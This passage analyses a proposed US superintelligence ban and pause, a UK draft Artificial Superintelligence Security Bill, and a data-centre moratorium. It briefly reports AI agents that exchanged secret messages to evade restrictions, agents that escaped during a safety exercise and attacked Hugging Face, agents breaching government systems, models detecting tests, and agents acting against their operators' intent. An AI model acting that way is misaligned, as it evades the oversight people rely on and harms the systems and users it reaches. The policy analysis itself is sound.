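The first limb raises a more immediate problem, because the strongest AI models are now close enough to human ability that small differences in wording matter. Suppose a regulator tests a leading public model of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on 100 cognitive tasks, from proving theorems and writing software to negotiating a contract and managing a long project. The regulator compares the model first with a typical adult, then with a specialist in each task. The scores below are invented, but they reflect that current models are much better at mathematics and programming than at work that requires sustained judgement.

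| Comparison | Model better | About equal | Model worse | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | Exceed in most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 75 | 10 | 15 | Covered (85 tasks) | Covered (75 tasks) |
| Specialist, model as sold | 35 | 20 | 45 | Probably covered (55 tasks) | Not covered (35 tasks) |
| Specialist, model after cheap changes | 55 | 15 | 30 | Covered (70 tasks) | Covered (55 tasks) |

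If the law means a typical adult, the model is illegal under either wording. If it means specialists, the answer depends on whether the 20 ties count. They do under "match or exceed", which brings the total to 55 tasks, and a prosecutor could plausibly call that a broad range. Under "exceed", the total is only 35 tasks, well short of most.

Suppose an engineer spends a week connecting the model to specialist databases, giving it longer to work on each problem and training it on some examples of expert work. The modified model beats the specialists at 55 tasks, so it is illegal under both wordings. If the ban extends to systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold, the model was illegal before the engineer changed it. Without that phrase, the company could keep selling the original model until somebody made those changes.

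Without the phrase, a developer could sell a deliberately weakened model and leave customers to remove the restrictions. But "easily" has no natural measure. A change that takes a large AI company an afternoon may be beyond a hospital or a small business. It also gets easier for everyone as tools improve, so a model that was legal when it went on sale could become illegal without changing. Drafters could avoid some of these problems by defining an easy modification as, for instance, one that uses less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

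The choice of tasks would matter as much as the choice of humans. A model would do better on a list of exam questions than on a list drawn from ordinary jobs, which include more of the long projects that models do badly. It is unclear from the published descriptions of the bill who would compile the list. This matters more than it would in a purely regulatory scheme because the bill carries prison terms, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

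Sanders and Casar probably do not mean to outlaw today's chatbots. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and moving from "match" to "exceed" would fit that aim. But the ban applies to deployment as well as development, so a court that followed the earlier wording could require companies to withdraw their best products.

### Precursor characteristics

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to give the designers significant help.

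Accounts differ on what happens to a system with one of these traits. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. If the traits are only warning signs, finding one would lead the department to examine the system more closely. But if they are grounds for prohibition, the bill bans a much wider class of AI than its title suggests, and the argument over "match or exceed" hardly matters.

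*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the stricter reading and objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release gives this objection some support by describing agents that exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. Scientific American reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software, which comes close to the trait of self-modification.

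Read literally, the list would also cover some harmless programs, such as a poker program that deceives its human opponents by bluffing. The drafters could fix this by specifying the kind of deception they fear, for example a model hiding its abilities from its testers. Supporters of the bill might also accept Reason's description and reply that systems which deceive their developers should come off the market. That position is coherent, but withdrawing existing products would need a different defence from banning something nobody has built.

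### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause has a much clearer scope than the ban. Stan reports that it applies to "advanced" systems, which the section-by-section summary defines as those that took 10^25 or more operations to train. A cluster of ten thousand chips that needed four months to perform 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in about twelve days. The lower threshold would cover many models that a 10^26 threshold would miss, possibly including some of the Anthropic models that Kaplan described. It would still leave out many smaller and specialised systems, which is presumably what Casar meant by saying that the bill would not pause everything.

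The pause would start as soon as the law took effect, without any triggering event or finding. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to the September summary, the department must also have established a process for reviewing models.

These conditions concern only the state of the government, so the pause could end before anyone has worked out how to control advanced AI systems. It could also last far longer than the sponsors expect, because Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director. A President who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured it could fill them quickly and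 approve weak rules. The "fully staffed" condition would be particularly hard to meet, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

The arrangement gives AI companies an unusual reason to want a regulator. Companies normally benefit when a new agency opens late, because they can carry on as before. Here, delay would keep their next models on hold, so their lobbyists would have to push for the department to open. They would no doubt also push for lenient rules.

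After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. Drug regulation in the United States similarly requires one permission before trials on people and another before sale. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

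With AI, unlike drugs, much of the danger may arise inside the company, between the two permissions. According to Axios, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a safety exercise. Approval before release could not have prevented that. The department's duty to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" might have, if its staff had access to the company's internal tests and the expertise to interpret them. The department would have to compete for such staff with the companies it regulated, which pay far more than the government.

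### Removal, destruction and punishment

The department would have powers over existing systems. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which the sponsors say include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

Removing a capability from a model is harder than removing a feature from ordinary software, because no single piece of code contains it. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the skill often remains, and further training can bring it back. If the law includes the phrase "can easily be modified", a company could train its model to behave harmlessly and still be breaking the law, because someone could easily undo that training.

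To destroy a system, a company would delete its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. This is simple if there is one copy in one data centre, but close to impossible once a developer has published the weights, since anyone may have downloaded them. Deletion is also irreversible, so a company would probably go to court before complying. The government would then have to decide whether the system could keep running in the meantime, since a system capable of disempowering humanity might do so before the court ruled.

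The penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors say is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the charter that lets a company legally exist.

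Including attempts partly solves the problem of banning a result, because a prosecutor would not have to wait for a company to succeed. The prosecutor would only have to show that the company intended to build superintelligence and had taken a substantial step towards it. Several companies have publicly announced that intention, but they could change how they describe their goals. A laboratory that had always described its goal as a very capable assistant would be much harder to convict than one that had promised its investors superintelligence, even if both were running the same experiments.

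The corporate penalty may also be less useful because it is so severe. Dissolving a company that serves hundreds of millions of people would disrupt its customers and employees as well as its managers, so officials might hesitate to seek dissolution for anything short of a catastrophe. Smaller penalties would be easier to use against a missed deadline or an incomplete plan, but the sponsors' summary does not mention any.

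### The rest of the world

The bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere, using international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements, but the American ban and pause would stay in force even if every other government refused.

Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports the reply that voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own level of risk, are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't address the concern that American law would not bind foreign competitors.

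Sanders addressed the worry more directly by urging Donald Trump to work with Chinese President Xi Jinping to limit AI, including by banning superintelligence. The sponsors released the bill's text during Xi's state visit to Washington. A day earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States was winning the AI race.

Export controls could slow some competitors by denying them advanced chips, though they would do little to slow a country that could make its own or manage with fewer. They might also make an agreement harder to reach, because a government the United States was already cutting off from chips would have less reason to trust an American offer to stop together.

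### Supporters and critics

Some of the bill's backers work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press in a statement that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which seems to fall short of endorsing the bill's permanent prohibition.

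These employees went much further than the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of two months earlier, which called only for the means to slow down. But the reports name just a few of them, while more than a thousand people signed the letter. Their support shows that some insiders want a ban, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

The bill came from the left. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Hill progressives regarded it as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent US politician to seek an outright ban, and thought that even if the bill failed, the move showed a belief that voters wanted much more aggressive AI policy. Sanders had looked for allies on the right, attending an AI conference in September alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon. None of the September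 reports names a Republican member of Congress who supported the bill.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, declined to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had argued for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. His criticism suggests that even groups worried about superintelligence may not unite behind a ban.

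The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Casar answers that the bill would leave many systems alone, and he spoke enthusiastically about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". How well this answers the objection depends on which systems produce the breakthroughs. A small model that predicts protein shapes could fall below the 10^25 threshold, and its development could continue as before. A general-purpose model that designs experiments and writes its own software would probably exceed the threshold, and could not be developed further until the department approved the plan.

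Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their products more advanced "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control". Casar complained in the September press release that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Both arguments strongly support licensing and inspection. To justify a permanent ban, supporters must also argue that no future evidence could show that superintelligence is safe enough to build, or at least that Congress should have to vote again before anyone tries to build it.

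## A ban defined by threat to the state: the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence as AI that could overpower the state. The American bill's definition depends instead on which humans an AI must outperform, and at which tasks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the UK bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced the American bill.

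The bill's text came from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence because it considers the technology an extinction risk. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. The draft would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in the UK. The ban would begin automatically three months after royal assent. The draft sets no condition for lifting the ban, so only a later Act could end it. The Home Secretary would enforce the ban, or could delegate enforcement to a public body.

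### Superintelligence as a threat to security

Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by undermining human authorities. The system must be able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work. The definition requires neither a particular level of intelligence nor harmful goals, so an AI that was mediocre at most jobs could qualify if it could shut down military communications.

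The verbs differ a lot in strength. A burglar who escapes has circumvented the police, and arguably so has a chatbot that helps a user hide a crime. Only the words "serious damage" exclude such cases. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) mentions AI agents that breached government systems in Australia and the United States. An agent that did this in Britain would probably have circumvented the government, but lawyers could dispute whether it was capable of serious damage.

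The clause also joins the four authorities with "and", so it is unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all of them or just one. A defence lawyer could argue that an AI able to paralyse the police but not the army falls outside the definition. The drafters probably mean any one of the four, and could fix the problem by saying so.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

Much of the draft deals with precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants. A precursor resource is a measurable input to AI development, and clause 4 would require the Home Secretary to designate computing capacity as one. The draft sets no limit on how much computing capacity anyone may use, but clause 12 would make the main suppliers keep a register of their customers, the amount each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is used for. Every supplier would have to report a suspicion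 that a customer was breaking the law.

A company could therefore train a model of any size if it obeyed the other rules. A compute threshold would become less effective as software improves, but without one, inspectors would have no simple number to check.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Clause 5 lists four: hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed robots. An ability qualifies only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Persuading people to express an opinion does not count as manipulation if the European Convention on Human Rights protects what they say.

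Under clause 13, developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data and not rewarding a model for hacking. They would also have to manage harmless abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones. This would be difficult for a company that sells a programming assistant, because a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. The Home Secretary would have to justify each precaution to Parliament and review the reasoning at least every six months.

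An accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, and clause 14 bans intentional work on it.

These rules on precursors would have little effect until the Home Secretary issued regulations. Under the draft, the minister "must" issue them, but there is no deadline, so a reluctant government could pass the law and leave its most important parts unused.

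### Intentional and reckless development

Clause 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitation includes trying to make a system materially better at any of the four skills. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into networks could therefore be guilty even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It could not defend itself by arguing that the work was beneficial or followed a voluntary safety code.

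Read literally, the prohibition would also cover some safety research. Testers sometimes train a model to hack so they can find out how dangerous it could become if misused, and the draft has no exemption for them. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would have to be careful about how it drew out their abilities.

Clause 8 defines the second offence, reckless development. A prosecutor would have to prove a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. They would also have to prove that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The court would presume that the risk existed if the work had materially improved a precursor skill.

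That presumption would apply very widely. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement made the day before Sobel presented the bill, reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete in AI Security Institute tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so almost every new frontier model would probably count as a material improvement in hacking.

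Most trials would then depend on whether the developer had acted reasonably. Failing to follow the precautions in clause 13 would usually be enough to prove recklessness, if the failure was connected with the risk. Extra precautions would help the developer only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, so even heavy spending on ways to control one after it was built would not count.

The recklessness offence would make it much easier to prosecute a company that says its goal is a very capable assistant. The American ban on attempts depends on what the company intended, whereas clause 8 would depend more on what it knew and how it responded.

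### An AI research agent in London

Clause 14 is the strictest part of the draft. It forbids work aimed at enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". Under clause 6, a system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage".

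Suppose a laboratory in London builds an agent to improve its training methods. On Friday evening a researcher asks the agent to cut the cost of training a language model by a tenth and goes home. Over the weekend the agent generates 40 possible changes and writes the code for them. It tests each on a small model, drops the failures and tries the best one on a larger model, and by Monday it has a cheaper method.

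The work is AI research, since clause 6 lists generating hypotheses and designing, training and testing AI systems. The agent chose its own methods, so it meets the first condition. The researcher set the objective but did not approve the 40 ideas or the move to a larger model, so the agent also meets the second. The people who built the agent for this purpose have committed an offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The researcher has probably committed one too, though someone who only used an agent built by others could argue that they were not *enabling* anything.

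Now suppose the agent stops at three points for the researcher to read and approve its proposals: after it lists its ideas, after it designs the experiments, and before it trains the larger model. The agent still does nearly all the work, but it no longer has material autonomy, so the project is legal under clause 14. That conclusion depends on the meaning of "material stage", which the draft does not define. If each of the 40 experiments is a separate stage, the project would need far more than three approvals.

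In a third, more troubling version, the agent asks for approval 40 times, and the researcher clicks "yes" each time without reading. For precursor skills, clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such wording, so a laboratory could argue that clicking "yes" without reading still counts as approval. The drafters could close this gap by repeating the phrase in clause 6.

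The bill might still cover the laboratory if it moved the agent to computers in Texas, because clause 38 applies if a substantial part of the technical, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. The same research would fall outside the bill if the whole team moved to Zurich.

The size of the model makes no difference. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which could include a spam filter. A doctoral student who built an agent to tune a small medical image classifier overnight could fall under clause 14, even though the classifier poses no plausible threat to the army. Reason's complaint that the American bill would criminalise existing AI applies at least as well here. A minimum amount of compute would exclude the student but would bring back a threshold that the draft avoids.

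Supporters can reply that the rule is aimed at large laboratories and that prosecutors would ignore the student. They can also say that they want a person involved at each stage. The rule would still slow research considerably, because an agent working overnight would have to wait until someone was available.

### Fines, prison and destruction

The penalties in clause 17 apply to the main ban, and clause 18 extends them to automated AI research. An individual could get up to life in prison, compared with 20 years under the American bill. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

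For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the calculation is:

- The maximum basic fine is 10 per cent of £10 billion, or £1 billion.
- Average daily turnover is £10 billion divided by 365, or about £27.4 million.
- The maximum daily fine is 5 per cent of that, or about £1.37 million.

Over a further year of offending, the daily fines could add another £500 million. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might pay this and carry on. The prison sentence and the power to stop the work would probably deter its managers more.

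The formula is weakest against a company that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue. The maximum fine is £18 million for any company with a turnover below £180 million, so a start-up could spend £5 billion of its investors' money on computing, earn nothing, and face the same maximum as a small software business. The clause also counts the turnover of the convicted company and does not mention its parent, so a prosecutor dealing with a subsidiary would want to convict the parent as well.

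A conviction would cost such a start-up much more than the fine. The court would have to order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence, including model weights, data, code and hardware, and then order the destruction of whatever investigators did not need. The bill makes no exception for a data centre that belongs to somebody else, so a cloud provider that had rented out its machines in good faith would have good reason to object.

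Employees could be liable too. Clause 22 treats anyone who takes part in another person's offence as having committed it. An engineer could escape conviction only by showing that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft softens this by requiring the Home Secretary to set up schemes that protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report accidents.

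### Powers to inspect and suspend

Clause 25 would let inspectors enter a laboratory or data centre, copy its records and test its AI systems. The Home Secretary could authorise an inspection if a company already had monitoring duties or if there was reasonable suspicion of an offence. Inspectors could bar the company from watching the tests, recording them or keeping the detailed results. This would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, though a model could still detect a test on its own, as some already do.

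Under clause 26, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity or switch off a system. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence. The notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum.

Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could give an emergency direction, even if no breach was suspected, when a system's hacking, manipulation or other precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months. The minister could renew it for six months at a time, after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. There is no limit on renewals, and neither House would have to vote.

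A company that had obeyed every rule could face an emergency direction that lasted for years. The direction must be proportionate, and the minister must consider less restrictive measures, so the company could ask a court to review the decision. But judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, and the draft creates no specialist tribunal to examine the technical evidence. A suspension notice can stop the same work with fewer safeguards, so a minister who could plausibly allege a likely breach would have little reason to issue an emergency direction.

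### The duty to seek a treaty

The draft applies only to activity in the UK, so on its own it would do little about a superintelligence built elsewhere. Clause 32 would therefore oblige the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The minister would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on progress. The domestic ban would remain in force even if other countries refused to agree.

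The draft would also require the government to have a plan, within six months of royal assent, for what to do if a superintelligence appeared in Britain or abroad. The plan would cover the police, the armed forces and essential infrastructure, and officials would have to rehearse it twice a year.

### The British and American definitions compared

The American bill's main definition measures an AI against human abilities. Its second part, which concerns AI able to disempower humanity, is closer to clause 3 but sets a much higher bar. The definitions give different results for some hypothetical systems:

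| System | US: human-level ability | US: disempowerment of humanity | UK: clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats specialists at most office and scientific work, but is poor at hacking and manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Can disable police and military networks, but is poor at most other work | Not covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Writes effective propaganda against the government, but is otherwise ordinary | Not covered | Arguable, because of the word "undermining" | Probably not covered |

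A definition based on human ability can forbid a harmless system and miss a dangerous specialised one. Clause 3 is less likely to make either mistake, which is a good reason to prefer it if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. It may be less suitable for people whose main fear is mass unemployment, because an AI that could do everybody's job would be legal as long as it did not threaten the state.

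It is easier to prove that a system meets the American definition, provided that someone first settles which tasks to test and which humans to compare it with. A prosecutor could then show a jury the model's scores. Under clause 3, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system *could* defeat the police or the intelligence services. The safest evidence would come from a simulated attack on a copy of a government network, but the defence could argue that the real network would have held. The government might also have to reveal weaknesses in its security, at least to the judge.

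Clause 3 has one advantage in court, which is that a test based on damage to national security doesn't require anyone to settle what superintelligence is. Ministers can avoid questions about superintelligence by saying that experts dispute the definition. One did so in January 2026, telling the Lords that the definition was the subject of debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

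On its own, the human-ability definition is more likely than clause 3 to apply before a dangerous system exists, because an AI could match people at most tasks before it could threaten a government. A system meets clause 3 only once it is already dangerous, but the British draft makes up for this with its rules on precursors. A prosecutor could bring a case over the weekend experiment in London without relying on clause 3 or proving that anybody was close to superintelligence. The American pause would also apply early, but it would last only until the new department was ready, while the British ban on automated research would be permanent.

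ControlAI has also promoted an amendment that would give ministers last-resort powers over AI, but it uses a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment as covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is probably narrower than clause 3, because a system would need all three capabilities. A campaign for legislation would benefit from choosing one definition.

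### The debates before the bill

ControlAI had spent months building support in Parliament before Sobel presented the bill. Sobel said more than 125 parliamentarians backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he quoted Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill.

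MPs discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating room where they cannot pass laws. The member who opened the debate thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare for it (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2025). Peers then raised superintelligence four times in less than four weeks. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2026).

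The most direct challenge to the government came on 29 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers in a question for short debate what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

In a speech published in part on Westminster Brief, Hunt argued from precedent, citing nuclear arms control in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hunt claimed that more than 98 per cent of countries had ratified these agreements, and thought that they had made the world safer despite their imperfections. Hunt also cited Mary Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation, which proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Britain adopted that rule long before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long, and other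 countries followed.

Warnock is the best of these precedents, since the country set a limit in advance on research it otherwise welcomed. But nothing in AI research is as easy to measure as Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research, and embryologists had much less money at stake than AI companies. Another speaker, a peer who had co-chaired Parliament's cross-party group on AI for nine years, welcomed the comparison and regretted that nobody had followed the Warnock approach that a Lords committee recommended eight years earlier (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

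Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government. The ministerial extracts in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) begin with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and economic growth. The House did not vote, and ministers did not propose a moratorium in the following months.

Five days later Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong answered that this was much debated, but that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's position looks rather uncomfortable, because ministers accepted that superintelligence might be four years away yet had no law ready for it.

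### Sobel's bill in the Commons

ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel presented it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists "Artificial superintelligence" as the ten-minute-rule motion for 8 September.

In his speech, Sobel treated superintelligence as a matter of sovereignty. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him saying it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure. He praised AI's benefits for science and medicine but argued that superintelligence would be an entity rather than a tool. His focus on sovereignty matches the draft, which puts the Home Secretary in charge and tests an AI by the harm it could do to the state.

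The Commons must have given Sobel permission to introduce the bill, since several outlets report that he introduced it. None mentions a division, so the motion probably passed without one, although reporters do not always record divisions.

Parliament also does not appear to have printed an official text. The clauses journalists have quoted come from ControlAI. Out-Law's version of clause 3 differs from the 42-clause draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". But in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security". If Sobel does have a text printed, it may differ from the draft in more important ways.

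The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November, but Sobel's bill had poor odds that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a bill on homes and planning first, followed by others on cancer, health in coastal communities and gambling. Any of these could have taken up hours of the available time.

The House almost certainly did not debate the superintelligence bill on the 13th. Less than a week later, Davies described a forthcoming debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would have been wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill there. The bill is also very unlikely to have passed without debate, since the government opposed it.

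### The letter to the Prime Minister

The government had rejected the bill before Sobel spoke. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The Labour left-winger John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also signed. The government repeated that it did not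 support the bill.

The letter had fewer signatories than the 125 parliamentarians whom Sobel counted as supporters of binding regulation. Some of those supporters may not have seen it in time. The lower number may also partly reflect that a promise to regulate powerful AI is easier to support than a bill that could send researchers to prison for life.

On the day of the letter, Goldsmith also asked the government in a written question about talks with other countries on the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He described cooperation on testing and an international measurement network that Britain chairs, and mentioned no talks about a ban. He said existing regulators would oversee most AI systems in the UK "at the point of use".

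This explains much of the disagreement. A regulator can check how a hospital or a bank uses an AI product, but an agent improving its successor inside a laboratory has no outside users. In the statement, Narayan acknowledged that AI agents had recently taken consequential actions their operators did not intend, and that the AI Security Institute itself was among the organisations reporting such incidents. Ministers could accept all this and still think ControlAI's draft went too far, but they had yet to say what narrower law they would prefer.

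### Ben Lake's debate

Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, secured the next chance to press them. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced Lake's debate for the evening of 26 October. But Davies dates it to Thursday 19 November and calls it the first of its kind in the chamber, so it was probably postponed.

Before the debate, Lake said that companies were racing to build systems able "to outcompete humanity". He planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", impose binding rules on the most powerful systems and lead international cooperation through the G20. The Backbench Business Committee, which chooses subjects that ordinary MPs propose, had allotted time for the debate. Such debates put pressure on ministers but cannot change the law.

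Burnham responded to similar concerns from MPs on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the Prime Minister reading out a letter from the AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute was very unsure whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and proposed international principles, the Manchester Compact, under which humans would always keep control. Clause 14 would have criminalised much of the work that the institute described.

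## Stopping the data centres

Both superintelligence bills require somebody to judge what an AI system can do, or how much of its developers' research it does. Sanders introduced a bill that avoids such judgements in March 2026, six months before he and Casar published their superintelligence bill. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building or upgrading the data centres where they train and run AI. The halt would last until Congress passed a set of laws on AI and expressly ended the halt. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, later introduced the same measure in the House of Representatives. Both versions went to committee. Legislators in Maine and New York passed their own halts, mainly out of concern about electricity and water.

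### Limiting the buildings instead of the models

The scale of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Developers can run their chips for longer, but competitors would overtake a model that took several years to train, so the number and speed of the chips set the practical limit. A government can therefore limit the scale of training by freezing both, without having to define superintelligence or test any model.

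The ten thousand chips that could perform 10^26 operations in four months would need 20 megawatts if each took 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. About 16,000 American homes use that much electricity. A building that draws this much power is hard to hide, and an inspector can stop work on it before any model is trained there. By contrast, most evidence of a breach of the British draft's ban on automated research would be in a laboratory's internal records.

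A halt on construction is also indiscriminate. Companies can use the same building to train a frontier model, recommend films and help radiologists read scans, and the halt would restrict all three.

### Which sites the bill covers

The U.S. Senate version, S. 4214, covers data centres that meet either of two tests. The first is that the operator uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale". The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, both of which are typical of AI hardware. An inspector can apply the second test without knowing what the computers are doing.

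A 30-megawatt warehouse of air-cooled servers that draw 8 kilowatts a rack would fail the second test. A liquid-cooled supercomputer of the same size would pass it, even if scientists used it only for conventional weather forecasting. So would a Bitcoin mine that submerged its machines in liquid. The first test has no minimum size, and the bill does not define "at scale", so it is unclear whether a 5-megawatt site that ran a chatbot for a few hospitals would count.

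The bill counts adjacent sites under common ownership as one data centre, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The company might instead place 19-megawatt sites in different towns and link them by fibre-optic cable. The bill also groups "otherwise connected sites", but a court would have to decide whether a cable counts as a connection. If it does not, the government would have to rely on the vaguer first test.

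The halt would begin on the day the bill became law. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. Upgrades to existing sites would also have to stop, but the bill does not define an upgrade. Since its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, replacing old chips with faster ones probably counts. If it doesn't, a company could keep adding computing power at its existing sites.

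### Only Congress could end the halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that do all of the following:

- require the federal government to approve AI products as safe and effective before release
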